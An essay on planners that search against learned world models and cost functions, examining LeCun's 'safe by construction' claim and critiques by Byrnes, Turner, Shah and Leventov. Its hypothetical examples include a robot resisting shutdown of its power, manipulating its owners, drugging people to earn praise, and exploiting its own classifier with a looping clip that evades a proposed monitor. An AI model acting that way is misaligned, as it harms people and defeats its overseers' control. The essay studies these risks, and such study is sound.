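# Planning at run time against learned cost functions, and the risk of exploiting their errors

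## How a run-time planner chooses an action

A run-time planner controls a robot or a software agent by working out each action at the moment of acting. It predicts the results of many possible courses of action, scores the predictions and carries out the course with the best score. Control engineers have done this for decades under the name model-predictive control (MPC), usually with equations of motion that they wrote themselves. AI researchers now replace those equations, and often the scoring rule too, with neural networks. Every such network is wrong in some cases, and a search through thousands of plans can settle on one that scores well only because the network is wrong about it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone optimizes it hard.

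In 2022, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out the best-known proposal for building a general AI system on this method. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. LeCun presents the design as safe by construction, but his critics argue that the search will find whatever errors the networks contain.

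### One planning cycle

Suppose a robot arm with a camera has to push a block to a marked spot on a table, and its operator has supplied a photograph of the table with the block already on that spot. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the planning cycle for this kind of system.

An encoder, a neural network $\Phi$, first turns the camera image $o_1$ into a vector of numbers, the latent state $z_1 = \Phi(o_1)$. It also encodes the operator's photograph as $z_{\text{goal}}$. Ideally the latent state keeps what matters for the task, such as the positions of the arm and the block, and drops irrelevant detail, such as the grain of the wood.

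Before the arm moves, the planner predicts where a candidate sequence of $H$ actions would lead. The world model $f$ takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The planner feeds that prediction back into $f$ with the next action, and repeats this until the sequence ends. Researchers call this a rollout, and $H$ the planning horizon.

A cost function scores the imagined ending. The usual choice is the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal's latent state, so the planner's whole task is to find

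$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \left\| \hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}} \right\|_2^2, \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t), \quad \hat z_1 = z_1.$$

A cost of zero means that the predicted final latent state is identical to that of the goal photograph. The planner uses the costs to improve its candidate action sequences, rolls the world model forward under the new ones, and repeats until its computing budget runs out. The arm then carries out all or just the first part of the lowest-cost sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

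The planner in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) scored 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 imagined futures per plan. Each sequence held five actions, and the system repeated each action for five time steps, so a plan reached 25 steps ahead. The system executed the full plan before planning again. The robot system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) instead replans after every action. It also uses a slightly different objective, scoring endings by the sum of absolute differences between the two vectors rather than the squared distance.

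Frequent replanning limits the damage from a drifting prediction, because the system updates its latent state from each new camera image. But the system still chooses each plan using the same world model and cost function, so if the model wrongly predicts that some motion will move the block, it will probably make the same mistake in the next search.

Developers train the world model on recorded triples of an observation, an action and the next observation. They adjust the network until the latent state it predicts is close to the encoding of the actual next observation. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this training optimizes one-step prediction on recorded behavior, while the planner uses the network to compare long action sequences, many of which resemble nothing in the recordings.

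### The planners in use

The cross-entropy method (CEM) starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution over action sequences. In a typical setup, such as the one in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, the planner draws 300 sequences, scores them all, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, and sets the distribution's mean and spread to match those 30. The next 300 draws then fall in a more promising region. After the last round, the mean becomes the plan. CEM uses only the scores, not the slope of the cost function, so it works on costs with jumps and flat stretches.

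Model-predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples, but it throws nothing away. It adds random noise to the current action sequence many times over, scores each noisy copy $a^{(i)}$, and replaces the sequence by a weighted average in which cheap copies count exponentially more than expensive ones:

$$a \leftarrow \sum_i w_i\, a^{(i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(-C_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(-C_j/\lambda)}.$$

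Here $C_i$ is the predicted cost of copy $i$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the average weights the copies with the lowest cost. When $\lambda$ is very small, the average nearly equals the single lowest-cost copy.

Gradient-based planning exploits the fact that the world model and the cost function are both differentiable. The planner starts from a random sequence, computes how the predicted cost would change if each action changed slightly, and moves all the actions a little in the direction that lowers it:

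$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\, \nabla_a C(a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Agrawal and colleagues take 100 such steps per plan. Each step needs one rollout and one backward pass through the network, against hundreds of rollouts for a round of CEM. The comparison in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reflects this difference in kind: there the researchers allowed CEM and MPPI 9,000 rollouts per decision and a gradient planner 3,000 rollouts with 3,000 backward passes.

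Gradient planners are fast but have not become the default. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) uses CEM because gradients through a latent world model are noisy and gradient planners are sensitive to the model's inaccuracies. Sampling planners also have several variants. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compares CEM and MPPI with iCEM, a version of CEM that reuses good candidates and uses noise that varies more smoothly over time, and with predictive sampling, which draws one batch and takes the lowest-cost sequence in it. Predictive sampling is the same procedure as best-of-n selection among language-model answers, applied to action sequences.

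During the search, all these methods choose among actions using only predicted cost. They get no new information from the real table until the arm moves.

### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) builds this cycle into a design for a complete agent. LeCun describes it as MPC in which the agent learns both the world model and the cost function, although one part of the cost stays fixed.

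The perception module is the encoder, which estimates the present state of the world from the sensors. The world model, which LeCun calls the most complex piece, fills in what perception has missed and predicts plausible futures. He wants it to work in an abstract representation, so that a car's world model doesn't have to predict every leaf on the roadside trees. He proposes building it as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns to predict the representation of a later observation instead of its pixels. Because the future is only partly predictable, the model takes an extra input that represents the unknown, such as whether the car in front will turn left or right.

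The cost module outputs one number, which LeCun calls the energy and explains as the agent's "discomfort." It is a sum of two parts:

$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The intrinsic cost, IC, is hard-wired. For a robot, its terms would register things like excessive force on a joint or a low battery. LeCun also suggests social terms, including one that makes human pain costly. He insists that learning must never alter the IC, to prevent an uncontrolled drift toward bad behavior. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also lists violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints.

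The trainable critic (TC) estimates costs beyond the planning horizon. A chess player does something similar when judging a position as bad without calculating to checkmate. The agent stores past states in a short-term memory, along with the intrinsic cost (IC) at each time. The critic then learns to predict later costs from earlier states, in the simplest case by minimizing $\|\mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - \mathrm{TC}(s_\tau)\|^2$, where $\delta$ is the delay.

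The actor is the planner. It proposes a sequence of actions and receives the total predicted cost, which is the sum of $C$ over all the predicted states. It then changes the sequence to lower that cost, using gradient steps or another search method, and sends the first action or the first few to the motors. The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among the open problems.

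The intrinsic cost is fixed only in a limited sense. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so it can change how much each hard-wired term counts, though not the term itself. The intrinsic cost also takes as input a state produced by perception or the world model, so even an unchangeable rule against touching people depends on a learned network to represent where the people are.

In a later talk, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) splits the objective differently, into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable terms meant to ensure safety. The agent minimizes both together, and the guardrail costs apply to every predicted state. For the robot arm, the task cost would depend on where the block ends up, and a guardrail cost would depend on whether the arm passes through someone's hand on the way. The same talk applies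 the scheme to planning at several levels. On a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport, a lower level plans to find a taxi, and each level has its own guardrails. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, keeps both the guardrails and the Paris example.

### Inference as energy minimization

LeCun treats planning as one instance of a broader operation. An energy-based model is a function $F(x, y)$ that gives a low number when $y$ is compatible with $x$ and a higher number when it is not. If $x$ is the first half of a video and $y$ a proposed second half, a plausible continuation gets low energy. To draw an inference from such a model is to search for the best partner for a given $x$:

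$$y^* = \arg\min_y F(x, y).$$

This is the same as the planning formula when $x$ is the current scene and the goal, $y$ is an action sequence, and $F$ is the predicted cost. A system could search over sentences or puzzle solutions in the same way.

When training an energy function, it is easy to lower the energy of the examples in the training data but hard to keep the energy high everywhere else. Without some provision for this, the function can become flat, with every $y$ equally good. Contrastive methods generate wrong answers and raise their energy, but only where those answers happen to lie, and the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. LeCun prefers regularized methods, which limit the total volume of the low-energy region. With either approach, a planner that minimizes energy can end up in any low spot that training has left by accident.

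### How a trained policy differs

A policy is a network that takes the latent state and outputs an action, $a = A(s)$, in one pass, without searching. LeCun's architecture also contains one. He calls this reactive behavior "Mode-1" and planning "Mode-2," and proposes that the agent train its policy to reproduce the plans found in Mode-2, much as a driver learns to change gears without thinking about it. The policy in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) chose its actions more than 100 times faster than CEM.

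A planner is more flexible than a policy because it can work toward a new goal photograph without further training, whereas a policy can handle only the kinds of task its training covered. In the 2024 talk, LeCun therefore advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a policy by trial and reward, in favor of MPC, and to use it only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction.

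On every cycle, a planner searches through possible plans for the one that a learned score rates best, which may be one that the score overrates. A policy can also make bad mistakes, but it does not involve this search at run time. The difference is partly one of timing, since reinforcement learning against a learned reward also optimizes a fallible score, but does so earlier, and developers can study the resulting behavior before they release the system. A planner given a new goal may produce a plan that nobody has seen.

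### Where a learned error can enter

The obvious source of error is the learned dynamics. The world model may predict that a block slides when it actually tips over. Small errors grow along a rollout because each prediction becomes the input to the next, and a few odd actions early in a sequence can move the latent state out of distribution, into a region unlike anything in the training data.

Errors can also lie in the representation. If the encoder gives nearly the same latent state to a cup in the gripper and a cup just beside it, a plan can reach zero cost and leave the cup on the table, even if the dynamics model is perfect. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) separated representation error from prediction error by computing the distance to the goal from real images taken after the arm had moved, rather than from the world model's predictions. This computed distance still tracked the arm's true distance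 from the goal less closely for the competing models than for the paper's own model, so prediction error could not be the whole explanation.

Distance between latent states is a convenient cost, but two states can be close in latent space and far apart in practice, such as positions on opposite sides of a wall. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (January 2026) addresses this by shaping the latent space so that distance represents the effort of reaching the goal. This replaces a crude cost with a learned one, which can have errors of its own. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026), on moving a simulated human body, used the visual similarity between predicted and desired images as the cost. The researchers suspected that CEM might be "hacking" that measure when it controlled every joint separately, but they did not test this.

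The search cannot distinguish these cases because it uses a single number, the cost. An erroneously low cost makes the planner more likely to choose an action, whichever network produced the error.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) restates this for any optimizer that pursues a goal through a proxy, a measurable but imperfect stand-in, and distinguishes four mechanisms by which it happens. For a planner, the proxy is the predicted cost, and the goal is what the operator wants to happen on the table.

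Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the candidates with the best scores will tend to be both good and lucky. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a better team than one who picks at random, but a worse one than expected from their heights. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

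In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes into a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Over the ordinary range of heights, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Wadlow needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, an out-of-distribution plan can have a very low predicted cost but a high true cost.

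Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, just as carrying an umbrella is correlated with rain but does not bring it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) describes how a learned scorer of written answers could have this problem. Informative answers tend to be long, so the scorer might learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting answers by score would then yield longer answers that are no better.

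In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims learns what the proxy is and manipulates it. Once players know that the coach selects on height, some will lie about theirs. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this can happen without an outside agent, because a large enough search space will contain some options that themselves carry out adversarial strategies. They also say that the variants appear in roughly this order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A system that has overcome one variant under weak search may still encounter the others under strong search.

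### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so as to make a neural network fail. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cat may call it something else after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. One standard recipe, the fast gradient sign method, needs a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right).$$

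Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the network's error and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change to any pixel. The gradient gives the direction of change in each pixel that increases the error, and the method changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction.

Gradient-based planning performs nearly the same computation as an adversarial attack on an image classifier. Both hold the network fixed and adjust its input along a gradient, but planning adjusts actions instead of pixels and uses predicted cost instead of classification error. The predicted cost may fall because the plan has improved or because the predictions have become worse. In the second case, the result is an adversarial plan, which the model predicts will succeed but which fails on execution. Such a plan needs no adversary, so it usually belongs under extremal Goodhart. The basic planning formula also has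 no equivalent of the small $\epsilon$ that keeps an altered photograph close to the original.

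## The safety claim and the argument against it

Developers make a language model behave well mostly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. They can test the result, but they cannot locate a specific rule in the network. LeCun proposes to write the rules into the cost that a planner minimizes, so that the system must take them into account whenever it chooses an action. In a talk in Paris, according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called such systems controllable and safe "by design not by fine-tuning."

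LeCun (2026) repeats this claim in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University. He calls the systems that his company, AMI Labs, is developing "controllable and safe" and says that guardrail objectives implement the safety constraints. AMI Labs promises planning "subject to safety guardrails" and names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses.

### Why LeCun expects planners to be safe

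The safety claim is that a planner predicts the outcome of a plan first, so it can discard a bad one before carrying it out. LeCun describes an agent that runs on a language model as going straight from a situation to an action, with no means of imagining what the action will do. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that acting this way "might be dangerous." In 2022 he gave the example of a car that learns by trial and error, which may need thousands of attempts before it slows down for bends, whereas people know enough physics to foresee the skid.

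In his 2024 talk, LeCun also offered a numerical argument against language models. If every token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer is correct only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the abilities LeCun now grants AI, which include writing code and winning the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same argument also applies to a world model that predicts step by step, since each prediction feeds the next.

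The safety claim depends more on the written objectives. LeCun points out that an engineer who programs each behavior has to foresee every condition, whereas a planner given an objective can find a new way to meet it when conditions change. He would limit the configurator to little more than reweighting the hard-wired terms, because more elaborate adjustments could make the agent's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control.

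With guardrails added, the planner's task becomes roughly

$$\min_{a_{1:H}} \; C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_{H+1}) + \sum_{t}\sum_{k} u_k\, G_k(\hat s_t),$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$, $G_k$ is one guardrail cost and $u_k$ its weight. In this form a guardrail is a price, and a plan that breaks it can still win by lowering the task cost enough. A designer can prevent that with a hard constraint, $G_k(\hat s_t) \le 0$ at every step, and the phrase "subject to" on the AMI Labs site suggests something of the kind. Either way, the guardrail protects the person standing next to the robot only as far as the world model's prediction is right.

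LeCun does not assume that it will always be right. The planner draws many values of $z$, the world model's extra input for whatever the agent cannot know, gets a different future for each, and can then choose a plan by its average cost plus a penalty for the spread, or by its worst case:

$$\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_z[C(a,z)] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_z[C(a,z)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_a \max_z\, C(a,z).$$

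On this basis LeCun holds that an agent can predict an outcome and quantify its uncertainty. The method takes a lot of computation, because $k$ possible values at each of $t$ steps make $k^t$ futures, and the planner has to prune most of them. The variance can also be misleading, because it measures disagreement only among the futures that the model generates. If the training data never included a block tipping over, perhaps none of those futures will include one, and the variance will be low even though the prediction is wrong.

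In the 2026 interview by LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that future systems should also predict how reliable their own predictions are. He has curiosity in mind. When the agent is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, much as infants learn about gravity by throwing toys off a highchair. A safety mechanism would use the same estimate for the opposite purpose, to keep the planner away from actions with uncertain results. Somebody has to decide when each use applies, because some settings, such as a chemical plant, are poor places to experiment.

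Toward the end of the 2024 talk, LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve, with the note "Preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space." So "safe by construction," a phrase from the same talk, describes a system that nobody has finished building. LeCun regards the fear of robots taking over as a projection of human nature onto machines. His answer to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, is trial and error and testing in sandboxes. He compares it to lawmaking, in which people already design objectives for "human and superhuman entities." The comparison is awkward, though, because companies obey written rules but also pay people to find gaps in them.

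### Byrnes's reconstruction of the intrinsic cost

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like designs, accepts in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the architecture may lead to controllable and even kind AI. But he argues that this will happen only if someone first works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired part of the cost, and that nobody knows how to do that.

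Byrnes worries about some of the cost terms LeCun suggests. A robot with a cost for low battery will favor plans that keep the battery charged. If its world model predicts that its owners might not recharge it, those plans could include sweet-talking them or getting to a charger without permission. Costs for pain and boredom have similar effects. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps control of the situation. Byrnes doubts that deleting these terms would solve much, since an agent plausibly needs curiosity to learn, and an innocent aim such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives.

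LeCun's counterweight is a set of social terms that make human company and praise rewarding and human pain costly. He describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation and invites LeCun to correct him. A robot flails around at random while its camera records. Paid workers then rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans ($q_1$), whether people nearby are experiencing joy ($q_2$), whether the robot is in human company ($q_3$), whether someone is praising it ($q_4$) and whether someone is in pain ($q_5$). A weighted average turns the ratings into one score per frame,

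$$P = w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + w_3 q_3 + w_4 q_4 - w_5 q_5.$$

Engineers train a neural network to predict $P$ from a frame, freeze its weights and install it in the intrinsic cost, where a high score counts as a low cost. Byrnes calls this network the Prosociality Score Model. It meets LeCun's immutability requirement because nothing the agent learns later can alter it.

If the robot strapped people into beds and kept them on morphine and heroin drips, and in their delirium they kept thanking it, the frame could get the best possible rating on all five questions. The network would be correctly registering company, joy, praise and an absence of pain, so the fault would be in the questions. Byrnes doesn't claim that a robot would do this, but he sees no strong reason to believe that it wouldn't, and he guesses that some failure of this general type is likely.

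His reconstruction applies more strongly to some guardrails than to others. A limit on the force at a joint can use a sensor reading directly and doesn't need a network to estimate human happiness. The problem arises with cost terms that no sensor can measure, which include most of what people would want a general-purpose assistant to respect.

### Exploits in the classifier and in the critic

Even with better questions, two networks would still have to generalize beyond their training data. The frozen classifier learned from labeled frames of a flailing robot but has to score whatever the robot sees in later years. The critic learned from the costs of past situations but has to estimate the costs of untried plans. Plenty of software faces unfamiliar inputs, but Byrnes is concerned that in LeCun's design the agent's own search selects the inputs based on their scores.

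For the classifier, Byrnes gives the example of a robot that learns to edit video. Films of happy people raise its prosociality score even when nobody in the room is happy, so the robot watches them and then begins to make its own. While adjusting the settings in iMovie, it finds a texture change that raises the score far higher than the film warrants. From then on, the best plan under its cost function is to play the clip in a loop. The clip is an adversarial example for the robot's own classifier. Byrnes admits that this isn't very frightening, at least until the robot begins to predict that people will switch the clip off.

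The world model makes no error in this example. The robot plays the clip and gets the very high score that the model predicted. A more accurate world model would only help the planner find the clip sooner.

The critic's errors can cause trouble during planning, before the agent has acted. Byrnes imagines an agent that can invent new technology and could therefore change the world in unprecedented ways. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of even one strange plan among the huge range available, a sufficiently thorough search for low cost will select that plan.

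Experience can correct an error in the critic but not one in the classifier. When the critic is too optimistic, the agent carries out its plan, the intrinsic cost comes out higher than estimated, and the next round of training corrects the critic, provided the damage does not prevent further training. When the classifier is wrong, the intrinsic cost comes out low, as the planner predicted, and the critic learns that odd textures are worth pursuing. LeCun wants immutability as a protection against drift, but it also prevents the agent from unlearning a flaw that was there from the start, which only its developers can repair.

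Byrnes also does not expect the problem to be easy to fix. Developers who discovered the iMovie clip could add it to the training data, but other inputs like it would remain. When he wrote, making a network robust against inputs chosen to fool it, far from anything it has seen, was an unsolved problem. He thinks a solution exists in principle, because most human brains contain some mechanism that produces kindness, but he objects to leaving the problem for later. He says that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, all other work should stop until somebody had settled whether it would care about people.

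### Turner's argument about graders

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had already made a more general argument in 2022 about any design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor aims only for a high grade. LeCun's planner fits this description, except that it seeks a low cost instead of a high grade.

Suppose developers want diamonds and build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The actor judges plans only by that estimate, so it will rank a plan that makes the grader return a million above one that makes a thousand diamonds, even if the first plan produces no diamonds. Turner expects the same failure when the task is to pet dogs or move a single strawberry, as long as the actor is very capable and has a wide range of plans to search, so he does not attribute the failure to the complexity of human values.

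He illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could get him to care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, which he predicts with a mental model of her. For a while the results look the same. Then the boy who seeks high ratings discovers that his model rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym, because his mother has a crush on the gym teacher. He studies a little less. Once he has become vastly more intelligent, he discovers that making a certain scribble on a blackboard, with his head at a certain angle, gets a rating of ten million from the model, which used to give eight or nine. The boy who values hard work has no reason to look for such a scribble, because making it isn't hard work.

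Turner exempts graders that developers use only in training. For example, a person may reward a robot each time it touches a diamond. The reward changes the robot's network, but the trained robot need not seek rewards. He also exempts someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, since that person's goal isn't a high fun rating. The argument doesn't require the grader to be a physical object that the actor could tamper with. It also applies to a formula that the agent computes internally, such as LeCun's cost module.

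The exemption covers less of LeCun's architecture than it may seem to, because his reactive policy learns by imitating plans that the search produced and would also imitate any exploits in them.

One remedy is to improve the grader as the actor improves, on the theory that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner thinks this theory holds for honest proposals but fails once the proposer knows how the judge works and is looking for its weak spots. He was about 95% confident, judging without experimental evidence, that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence. He is also skeptical of quantilization, which picks at random from the better plans instead of taking the best, because it needs a starting pool of mostly good plans.

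### Replies to Turner

One commenter objected that planning is too useful to give up. The commenter argued that people will build systems that generate plans and pick the best, and that no safe algorithm can yet replace them. Unless planning turns out to work badly, or everyone agrees to avoid it, somebody will have to find an objective that a planner can pursue without disempowering humanity. Turner answered that he objected only to making the grade itself the goal, not to planning, but he conceded that he had no way to capture the benefits of search without its risks. The exchange leaves the hazard in LeCun's proposal unresolved and offers no alternative to engineers who need a planner soon.

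Another commenter thought that an agent that searches for the best plan would defeat one that limits its search. Turner expected the reverse. He argued that an agent that considers every possible plan has to protect its scoring against errors that any of them could exploit, which would take a lot of resources, while a sensible agent would avoid the kinds of plans likely to exploit such errors. The commenter asked how the agent would know which plans to avoid, since people search only a little and still talk themselves into joining cults.

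Some participants in the discussion argued that taking the top-scoring plan is unrealistic, because under uncertainty it mostly selects noise, and that a competent agent would spread its choice over the good plans in proportion to an exponential of their value. MPPI already uses this weighting when it averages noisy copies of a plan. Suppose 999 plans have a predicted cost of 10, one plan has a falsely low cost, and $\lambda = 1$. If the false plan's predicted cost is 8, it receives 0.7% of the weight, but if the cost is 0, it receives 96%. The weighting therefore protects against small errors but does very little against the large ones that concern Turner and Byrnes.

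Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted the argument against systems that search a large space of plans for the best predicted score. He disputed the conclusion that developers should build something else, arguing that the alternative carries a version of the same risk. The mother who wants her son to value hard work might instead raise one who values difficulty, who then enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. A developer who rewards a robot for making diamonds might accidentally reward it once for a picture of diamonds, and end up with a robot that makes pictures. Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans is not inherently safe, because whatever generated those plans may have selected them for the wrong quality.

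Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular actor cannot exploit its remaining errors. He cares about the size of the gap between what the grader approves and what people want, and thinks some gaps are small enough to ignore. Turner replied that flawed values and flawed graders behave differently. A person whose love for his mother is slightly flawed can still treat her well for a lifetime. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and if a grader badly overrates one of them, Turner argued, that plan will eventually be chosen. His reply depends on the search being strong enough to reach that plan, while Shah's position depends on errors staying small under whatever search the agent can manage, and neither had measurements to support his position.

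Byrnes complicates the argument by arguing that what a person calls an exploit of the critic would be a brilliant and unconventional solution from the agent's standpoint. In comments on Turner's posts, he described a programmer who wants diamonds as she understands them and gives an AI system a direct desire for diamonds as the system represents them. Where the two concepts differ, the system will make things that she regards as fakes. Turner's picture shows no conflict only because it leaves out the programmer. Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting only to simple, static graders that ignore how suspicious a plan looks and that face an enormous range of unconventional options. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

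The narrower target of Byrnes's argument still matches LeCun's intrinsic cost reasonably well, since that cost is static by design. The argument applies less to the critic, which keeps learning. Some of the guardrails could in principle penalize plans that look suspicious, although LeCun has not described how.

Another reply is that if the grader exists only inside the agent, a plan that fools it has no obvious connection with dangerous behavior. A fooled robot arm may just wave in the air beside the block. Turner answered that an open-ended world contains more plans, and more ways to mislead a grader, than a closed game does. That makes exploits more likely, but it doesn't make them harmful. To get from a wrong score to a catastrophe, the argument also requires an agent powerful enough for its mistakes to matter, or an exploit that gives the agent something to defend, as the iMovie clip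 does.

### Leventov's modified architecture

Roman Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, tries to repair the design with additions to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture, which plans at several levels of detail. The main addition is an "Altruism Controller," a module that tracks how much of a plan's predicted cost comes from social terms and how much from self-serving ones such as power and resources. The normal balance depends on the level of planning. For example, a household robot should give the most weight to saving energy when it opens a cabinet to find a knife, but to the happiness of the people around it when it plans a whole day. If the balance looks unusual for the context, or the context itself is new, the controller makes the agent replan at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor.

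This could catch a robot that organizes its whole day around its battery. It would work less well in Byrnes's iMovie case, because the exploit there raises the social score. The robot looping its clip would look exceptionally altruistic to a module that monitors the balance of terms. Only the check for new contexts could raise an alarm, and that check would itself have to recognize an input unlike the training data.

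Leventov suggests guarding against the classifier's errors by adding many components to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan respects a human discipline such as ethics, epistemology, physics or game theory. A plan would then have to pass every component's check, which is harder than exploiting one component's errors, unless the components share the same errors. He acknowledges that people disagree about ethics and epistemology, and that the work might take a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also isn't sure that a network can learn such disciplines from labeled examples. He recommends addressing the critic's errors on new plans by relying more on scientific models than on intuitive guesses, and by keeping humans and AI systems in continual agreement about those models.

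Leventov does not claim that his proposal guarantees safety. The controller could fail, or the robot could tamper with it, though a robot able to do that could also tamper with LeCun's "immutable" cost. He notes that other practical approaches to alignment also lack proofs of safety. A commenter replied that he didn't have even a vague idea what source code would correspond to the proposal, and still wouldn't if one person's opinion settled every question of ethics and philosophy. The same objection applies to LeCun's social terms, which he describes in only a few phrases.

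### The premises that need measurement

Part of the case against LeCun follows from logic alone. A procedure that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost will choose a bad plan over a good one if the bad plan's predicted cost is mistakenly lower. How often this happens and how much it matters are empirical questions about the networks and planners.

The risk depends partly on how common exploitable errors are among the plans that a planner considers. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is scored wrongly enough to beat every accurately scored plan. Someone who picks from five independent candidates will encounter such a plan about 0.05% of the time, and a search through 9,000 candidates will encounter one about 59% of the time. If the rate were one in a billion, the risk would be negligible in both cases. Turner and Byrnes treat such errors as nearly certain to exist in a wide enough space,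 and the ease of fooling image classifiers gives their view some support. But an attack on a classifier can set each pixel separately, whereas a robot's planner can reach only the states that its actions lead to in the world model.

Turner's argument also depends on how hard the planner searches, and it is strongest for an agent that considers every plan. With ten possible moves at each of 25 steps, there are $10^{25}$ plans, and planners examine only a tiny fraction of them. But the number of plans examined is a poor measure of optimization pressure. CEM and gradient planners both move toward low predicted costs, so either can reach a rare error in the cost function without having to find it by chance.

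Feedback may also correct errors. A robot that replans after every action will soon receive an image showing that the block hasn't moved, and LeCun would use the difference between prediction and outcome to adjust the world model or the critic. For this to work, the difference has to show up in the latent state, the correction has to remove more errors than the next search uncovers, and the robot and the people around it have to survive the first failure. An arm that misses a block can try again, but a controller in a chemical plant may not get a second attempt. With the looping film, there is no difference between prediction and outcome to learn from.

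## What mathematics says about picking the best-scoring option

The harm a flawed score does depends on how its errors are distributed. Statisticians have studied this with a simplified planner that draws $n$ candidate plans, scores each once and picks the best. In most of this work higher scores are better, so a planner's score is its predicted cost with the sign reversed.

### The optimizer's curse

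*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The chosen option's error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

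In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With ten options, the highest estimate averages 1.54.

The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to get the highest score. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. The original article gave 0.22 for this case. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a fault in their simulation. Errors shared by all the options also do less damage than separate ones. If a miscalibrated camera makes every plan look too good by the same small amount, the ranking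 of the plans stays the same.

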